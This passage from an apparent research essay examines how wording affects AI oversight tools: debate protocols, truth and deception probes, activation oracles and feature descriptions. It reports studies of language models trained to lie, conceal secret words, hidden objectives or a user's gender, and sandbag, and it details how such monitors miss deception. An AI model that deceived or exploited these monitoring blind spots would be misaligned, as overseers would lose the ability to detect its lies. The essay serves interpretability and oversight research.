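A smaller ρ means a sturdier argument. In the paper's example, the claim is that most studies of a drug find that it works, and two-thirds of them do. If there are 600 studies, 400 support the drug, and about 100 of those would have to be wrong to remove the majority. If a random 100 of the 400 are wrong, each of the 400 has a one-in-four chance of being wrong, and the majority is certain to disappear, so ρ is 4. An argument that needs all 20 of its steps to be true has a ρ of 20, because one wrong step is enough to break it.

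An earlier version of the paper defined stability using conditional probabilities, which made its main theorem wrong. The definition above comes from the July 2026 revision, which instead limits the overall probability that each subclaim's answer changes.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues apply the definition to Bob's estimates, but it also shows how much sensitivity to wording could matter. Suppose a small change of wording alters people's answers to each subclaim 2% of the time. The conclusion about the drug then changes at most 8% of the time, while the conclusion of the 20-step argument could change up to 40% of the time. The limit grows with each level of subclaims. If ρ is 4 at every level, it is 16 × ε after two levels and 256 × ε after four, so a 0.4% error rate at the bottom could in the worst case overturn the claim at the top. Real errors would usually do less damage, because they would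 reach the limit only if they fell where they affect the conclusion most.

Misreadings that are rare for every subclaim are therefore tolerable in a stable argument, even if they tend to occur together. But if every judge misreads a phrase in a subclaim, the probability of a wrong answer to that subclaim is 1, so ε is 1 and the inequality guarantees nothing.

The paper requires stability only for usefulness. Without stability, an honest Alice may be unable to establish a true claim, but Bob can still win on average against false ones. Sensitivity to wording would then mainly make the system reject good arguments, which is inconvenient but fairly safe. However, this safety depends on the last round, where the theorem treats the human answer as the truth. If judges consistently misread the final question, Bob does best by predicting the misreading, and the protocol may reward Alice for a claim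 that is false under the intended meaning.

The open work in UK AISI's agenda includes tests of prover-estimator debate with human participants and experiments on how small changes affect oversight methods. Researchers could combine the two by writing each subclaim in two ways meant to be equivalent and randomly choosing which version judges see. If the choice changed the answers to each subclaim by at most 3 percentage points but changed the final verdicts by 30, ρ would have to be at least 10 for that argument. Like any split-ballot experiment, this one would miss a misreading common to both versions, and the argument would then look more stable than it is.

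## Wording in interpretability probes

Interpretability researchers look for evidence inside the model, whereas a debate judge has only the debaters' words to go on. A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, called activations, which it revises layer by layer. If those numbers differ between honest answers and lies, a monitor could catch lies without trusting anything the model writes. Researchers still need words to say what the monitor should look for and what its readings mean, so people can still misread the question.

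The simplest monitor is a linear probe. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b)))

The h's are activations from one layer, the w's are weights, and b is a constant. If the activations are 2 and −1, the weights are 1 and 0.5, and b is 0, the total is 1.5 and p is 0.82. Real probes use thousands of activations. To train one, researchers run the model on labelled examples, such as true and false statements, and adjust the weights until the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. They often test the probe with AUROC, the chance that a random true example scores higher than a random false one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means the probe ranks every pair backwards.

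To train a probe, researchers choose a question that decides the labels, such as "Is this statement true?" The training procedure receives the labels but not the question, and it uses any pattern in the activations that reproduces those labels, so researchers may misread what the probe detects. Other people may also misread the name given to the finished probe. A newer tool, the activation oracle, is a language model that receives another model's activations and answers questions about them in English. It may answer a different question from the one a person asked.

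### Labels that fit more than one question

Labels are hard to get when nobody knows the right answers. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) presented a method that needs none, called contrast-consistent search. It completes each question once with "Yes" and once with "No", and trains a probe to give the two versions probabilities p₁ and p₂ of being true. Training makes this penalty as small as possible:

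penalty = (p₁ − (1 − p₂))² + min(p₁, p₂)²

The first term is zero when the probabilities add up to 1, and the second is small when the probe is confident. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a penalty of 0.01, and two probabilities of 0.5 give 0.25. Truth fits this pattern well, because exactly one of the two answers is right.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that arbitrary features can satisfy the same condition. Suppose each question comes with the opinion of a character called Alice. A probe that gives 1 to the version Alice agrees with and 0 to the other has a penalty of zero, however often she is wrong. Their experiments showed that the unsupervised methods of the time found whatever feature was most prominent in the activations, which could be a character's opinion instead of the model's knowledge.

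Supplying correct labels may not solve the problem. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) describes a game in which the model's instructions give the value of an access flag, either 0 or 1. A speaker then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the value. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It answers with one of two letters, whose meanings change at random on every trial so that a probe can't succeed by detecting a particular letter.

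| When the flag is 1 | Ally asks | Rival asks |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 1 | 1 |
| Answer the game prescribes | 1 | 0 |

A researcher might train a truth probe on the ally conversations alone, where the model has no reason to lie. But in those conversations, "What is the true value?" and "What is the model supposed to say?" always have the same answer, so labeling by either question produces the same probe. In the rival conversations, the two answers are always opposite, so if the probe has an AUROC of 0.2 for the truth, it must have an AUROC of 0.8 for the prescribed answer.

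Jayabahu rewarded a Gemma-2-9B model for playing a game with allies and rivals until it lied to rivals on every test trial. At the final layer, a probe trained only on ally conversations had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the truth across three training runs. A probe trained on both ally and rival conversations scored 1.000 on the same test activations, so the truth could still be decoded from them. Someone who saw only the first score might wrongly conclude that the model had hidden or lost the truth.

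The second probe also had 700 examples instead of 350, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of separating the labels. The instructions state the flag's value, so the probe may just have found a stored copy of it. None of the tested models deceived reliably when they had to infer the value.

Identical labels don't determine which property a probe will follow. Two other models learned to always give rivals the same value, and probes trained on their ally conversations still tracked the truth fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969. Retraining a probe can also change what it follows. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B differently worded instructions to deceive rivals. Under one version, a newly trained probe had an AUROC of 0.080 with rivals, while a probe carried over from another version had 0.986. Both had identified the truth perfectly in the ally conversations, so further tests on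 allies couldn't have distinguished them, just as asking about an end table can't reveal that a respondent counts lamps as furniture.

### What counts as a lie

Suppose a chatbot playing a flat-earther says that the Earth is flat. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, define a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false. They note that a model playing a role may sincerely adopt the character's belief, in which case it isn't lying. von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, instead compare the statement with what the model says as an ordinary assistant, so they count the chatbot's claim as a lie. They chose this definition for safety reasons, because the user sees the same falsehood either way. A buyer can't tell from the name "lie detector" which definition its makers used.

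To test existing probes against their definition, von Klinski and colleagues collected 8,916 answers from three models to about 1,500 yes-or-no questions. Each model answered every question once as a helpful assistant and once as one of 15 characters, such as an astrologer, a medieval physician or a loyal Party member from *1984*. The assistant answers were true and the character answers were false, so a probe could identify the false answers from the instructions alone. In a harder version, the researchers therefore placed both the true and the false answers after the instruction to play the character.

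They also tested whether probes confuse true answers with answers that follow instructions. In one example, the model has to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", breaks the formatting rule, and the false one, "[11]", follows it. The table gives the AUROC on Llama 3.3 70B for five of the eight older probes and a new one.

| Training examples | Each answer after its own instruction | Both after the character instruction | Truth against obedience |
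|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Facts after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.046 |
| Statements, plus questions with an order to answer falsely | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

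An AUROC of 0.032 means that the probe nearly always ranked the obedient falsehood as more truthful than the disobedient truth. But obedience can't fully explain the failures with characters. The same probe scored 0.901 in the harder character test, where the true answer also went against the instructions. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe did almost perfectly on the obedience test and two similar ones, but scored only 0.171 when both answers followed the character instruction, so something else must have caused the low score. Von Klinski and colleagues expect that other confusions remain to be found.

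Their new probe uses much the same remedy as Jayabahu's second one. In a third of its training examples, the model is instructed to answer falsely, so the obedient answer is the false one. The probe's perfect score on the obedience test is therefore unsurprising, as they acknowledge. The character results are more impressive, because its training data contained no such characters.

### Many kinds of deception under one name

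"Deception" covers bluffing, exaggeration, concealment and more. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) studied probes whose training examples pair the same facts with two instructions. One is "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world", and the other replaces "honest" with "deceptive". They left out the activations from the last five tokens (words or parts of words) of each statement so that the probe would learn from the instruction and not from whether the statement turned out to be true.

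Researchers trained 2,000 deception probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the instructions, the facts, the layer and the tokens. The instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, the layer 2.7% and the choice of facts 2.5%. On Llama 3.3 70B, the instructions explained 71.0%. What a probe detects depends largely on how the model interprets an instruction such as "Pretend you are a deceptive person". The model may represent this as playing a part, which would help explain why earlier deception probes often flagged fiction and role-play as deception.

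Natarajan and colleagues wrote instructions for particular kinds of deception and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets. The standard instructions gave a mean AUROC of 0.689. The best single probe, which they chose using separate examples, reached 0.721, and picking the best probe for each dataset raised the mean to 0.797. The last figure is too high because they picked those probes after seeing the results, and the highest of many noisy scores is high partly by luck.

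Some of the matches make sense. On a dataset of lies told under pressure, the standard probe scored 0.374 and one trained on dishonesty under pressure scored 0.697. Instructions about concealment worked well for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. In tests on synthetic data, matched probes often beat the standard one when the kind of deception was known beforehand. The researchers recommend deciding which kind matters and using a probe made for it. A narrower name would also help, because someone who buys a "concealment probe" is less likely to rely on it to catch bluffing.

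### Three ways to ask "Did you lie?"

Cooney and colleagues made a question part of their probe. After the model has answered something, they ask whether it lied in its last message, and the probe uses the activations at the model's "yes" or "no". They trained separate probes for two other phrasings and tested all three on models instructed to lie or to be honest. The table gives the median balanced accuracy across models and the balanced accuracy for two models on which the ranking of the phrasings differed.

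| Follow-up question | Median | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did you lie? | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Were you being honest? | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Was the answer truthful? | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.79 |

"Did you lie?" was the best question outright on 15 of the 30 models listed, and at least one alternative beat it on 12. The small difference between the medians therefore hides some large differences between models, in both directions. An auditor who knew only the medians could easily choose the worse question for a particular model.

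The three questions differ in meaning. For example, someone who makes an innocent mistake is being honest, but their answer isn't truthful. The experiment couldn't show whether the models distinguished between the two, because the researchers kept only questions that each model could answer correctly, which excluded innocent mistakes. The researchers also trained each probe on answers to its own question, so training could make up for an odd phrasing. The results don't show what would happen if somebody reworded the question after training.

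The meaning of the question may not matter much. An older detector uses 50 yes-or-no questions that have nothing to do with lying and looks for a pattern in how strongly the model favors yes or no. In the same study, it still had a median balanced accuracy of 0.81 across 20 models.

Both methods did much worse on 13 models that the researchers had trained to lie. One of these models treats the user as a woman when it translates into French, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked. Median balanced accuracy fell from 0.81 to 0.65 for the "Did you lie?" probe and from 0.85 to 0.50 (chance) for the unrelated questions. The probe still reached 0.85 when a model hid the user's gender because it was instructed to, so the extra training probably caused the probe's decline.

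Wording can matter a lot when researchers rely on a model's own reply. Llama 3.3 70B said yes when Cooney and colleagues asked whether it had a hidden objective, and no when they asked whether it had a secret objective. A version that other researchers had trained to have such an objective gave the same two answers. An auditor who asked only the first question would have got a false yes from the ordinary model, and one who asked only the second would have got a false no from the trained model.

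### Putting questions to an activation oracle

An activation oracle is usually a copy of the model under study, with some extra training. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, give it a prompt that contains placeholder symbols followed by a question. At each placeholder, the software adds the other model's activations v to the oracle's own activations h, after rescaling them to the same length:

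h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

The oracle then answers in ordinary text. The researchers trained it on about a million examples of three kinds: questions about the instructions a model had received, yes-or-no questions about a text, and requests to predict the words before or after a passage. In one test, they used models trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that examined the model's internals.

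For each test, Karvonen and colleagues wrote two questions, chose the better one using separate validation prompts, and reported its result. This is a reasonable way to find out what an oracle can do, but an auditor searching for an unknown objective has no examples with known answers to use for comparing questions.

Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, measured how much the question can matter. The test used an easy puzzle in which someone wants to wash their car at a car wash 100 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. They have to drive because the car needs to be there, but Qwen3-8B recommended walking in 194 of 210 runs. For 16 of those runs, Jo gave an oracle the activations from the point where the model stated its recommendation, then asked it different questions about the same activations.

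| Question to the oracle | Correct answers out of 16 |
|---|---|
| "What answer is this model going to give?" | 2 |
| "What is the model recommending?" | 7 |
| "Is the model going to say walk or drive?" | 11 |

The difference between 2 and 11 is unlikely to be chance, but the difference between 7 and 11 could be. The test used one puzzle and one small model, so the numbers may not carry over to other cases. They do show that an oracle can fail to report something it would have reported in answer to a different question.

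In six other runs, the closed question came before the model had stated its recommendation. The model eventually said "drive" in all six, but the oracle answered "walk" in five of them. Jo suggests that the model leaned towards walking until late in its reasoning. If so, the oracle reported what the model was inclined to say at that moment, although the question was about what it would eventually say. The oracle may also have been wrong, or influenced by nearby text. When only "walk" appeared near the activations, it answered "walk" 12 times out of 13.

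### Why naming the options helps

The closed question makes clear what kind of answer is wanted. An oracle asked "What answer is this model going to give?" could reasonably reply "a recommendation" or "a short one". The closed question also resembles the yes-or-no questions in the oracle's training, which is Jo's own explanation.

The oracle's correct answers could have been lucky guesses, since a coin toss would get eight of the 16 right. Jo checked this by asking the same question about activations from unrelated texts, such as recipes and computer code. The oracle answered "drive" in 19 of 23 cases. If it had answered that way about the car wash, it would have got only about three of the 16 right.

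Limiting the possible answers can help even when the question stays the same. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, tested four oracles on secret words, with 6,000 samples for each method. When an oracle could write anything, it named the right word 22% to 43% of the time. When the researchers instead took whichever of the 20 possible words the oracle assigned the highest probability, accuracy rose to between 53% and 65%. Random guessing would be right 5% of the time.

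Nearly all the wrong answers in free text named none of the 20 words. The oracles wrote generic words such as "secret", "password" or "yes", often repeating a word from the question, as in answering "secret" to "What is the secret word in this text?" In 32% to 48% of these cases, scoring the candidates identified the right word, so the information had reached the oracle. Torrielli and colleagues explain that probability is divided among all possible replies, and a generic word can end up more probable than the correct one. In Tourangeau's terms, some of these failures probably happened in selecting a response rather than in understanding the question.

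To write a closed question, an auditor has to know what the possible answers might be, and the question gets an answer even if none of them is right. The order of the options may also affect the answer, so *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asks whether a model believes it is "in evaluation or in deployment", asks again with the options reversed, and averages the results. Averaging cancels the effect of a preference for whichever option comes last, but not of a preference for the word "deployment".

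### What a negative answer can mean

An oracle may fail to report a hidden goal because the model doesn't have one or because the researchers took activations from the wrong layer. In Torrielli and colleagues' study, accuracy on one model was 6% with activations from halfway through the model and 41% with those from three-quarters of the way through.

An oracle may also answer no by default. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) found that oracles based on Qwen models often do. One oracle's answers to questions about sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, were 50% accurate, which is no better than chance. But it usually gave "yes" a higher probability when the right answer was yes, with an AUROC of 0.83, so its probabilities contained useful information that its written answers did not show. Rephrasing questions also changed the AUROC less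 than it changed the accuracy.

Training can teach an oracle not to report something. In the clearest case in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (Bersia and Gaintseva, 2026), an oracle trained on the ordinary model named another model's secret word 94% of the time. Oracles trained on models with other secret words named it 71% of the time, and those trained on a model with the same secret word named it only 35% of the time. Bersia and Gaintseva had expected training on a model with a particular secret word to make an oracle especially good at reading that model. Linear probes could still find the word inside the oracles that failed to say it. Neither a misread question nor missing information explains this result well, and rewording the question might not fix it.

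To interpret a negative answer, researchers need a positive control, a case in which they know the information is there. Suppose a hidden goal is as likely as not, and the oracle reports a goal in 5% of models that don't have one. If one wording of a question detects a real goal 11 times out of 16, a negative answer lowers the probability of a goal from 50% to about 25%. If another wording detects one only twice in 16 times, a negative answer lowers the probability to about 48%, which is almost no evidence. The strength of the evidence depends on the wording, so, as Jo argues, each wording needs its own control.

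A control should also be about as hard as the real task. Jo's activations came from the words of the model's recommendation, so the oracle could succeed partly by recovering that text. A question that passes such a test may still fail when the model never writes the answer down. Secret-word models are a harder control, though a concealed word is still much simpler to report than a concealed goal.

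### Vague answers and stated confidence

Researchers have to ask open questions when nobody knows what the answer might be, but oracles tend to answer such questions vaguely or make things up. Bauer and colleagues blame some of this on training questions about details that the activations may not contain, which reward guessing. They had a language model split another model's written reasoning in two and write questions about the second part that the activations from the first part could plausibly answer. Together with other changes, this raised the oracle's score for giving concrete answers from 0.076 to 0.205, on a scale where chance is zero. The new oracle also made things up less often, but Bauer and colleagues say it still does so frequently.

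Asking an oracle how sure it is doesn't help identify its correct answers. The Gemma-2-9B oracle in Torrielli and colleagues' study gave its confidence as 100 out of 100 almost every time, although only 22% of its answers were right. Repeating the question works better. Bauer and colleagues asked for the secret word ten times and kept an answer only if at least eight replies matched. They kept answers in 19% of cases, and 94% of those were correct, compared with 47% before filtering.

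As with human raters, agreement among replies can't reveal a misreading that the oracle makes every time. Agreement does help catch some mistakes of this sort, because when an oracle just repeated a word from the question, its twenty replies usually agreed less than when it was right.

### Reading a feature's description

Another way to study activations is to divide them into thousands of *features*, patterns that become active on particular kinds of text. A language model then looks at the texts that activate a feature most and writes a short description of it. These descriptions can mislead as badly as the name "lie detector" does. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) discusses one feature that people had labelled as verbs about the physical or human body. According to the automatic description, it responds to words for physical actions and states involving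 force or effort. The texts themselves suggest that it instead responds to verbs that take a body part as their object or subject. The feature may have no exact English name, which would make it a small example of Christiano's problem of mismatched concepts.

Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Regexes*, try to make descriptions less ambiguous with a simple notation. If a description is just "color", a reader can't tell whether the feature responds to that exact word, to forms such as "coloring", or to the names of colors. The notation marks these as a symbol, a lexeme and a field, respectively. It can also specify a context, so a feature could match "Green Party" but not "green apple". The descriptions were about as accurate as those from two common methods that use ordinary English, and shorter, with a median length of 41 characters compared with 55 and 139.

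The language model GPT-4o-mini both wrote the descriptions and judged their accuracy. As with simulated users, a high score could mean that the model understands its own phrasing, even if people would take it differently. Boggust and colleagues also ran user studies and found that their notation helped people form accurate ideas of what features do. This is encouraging evidence about human readers, but the notation still contains ordinary words, so a person has to decide what counts as a "political title" or a political context.

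Feature descriptions are easier to test than most wording in AI research, because anyone can run a sentence through the model and see whether the feature activates. Researchers could show people the description about force and effort and ask which sentence would activate the feature, "She pushed the cart" or "He blinked his eyes". If people chose the first sentence but the feature responded to the second, the description would have misled them.
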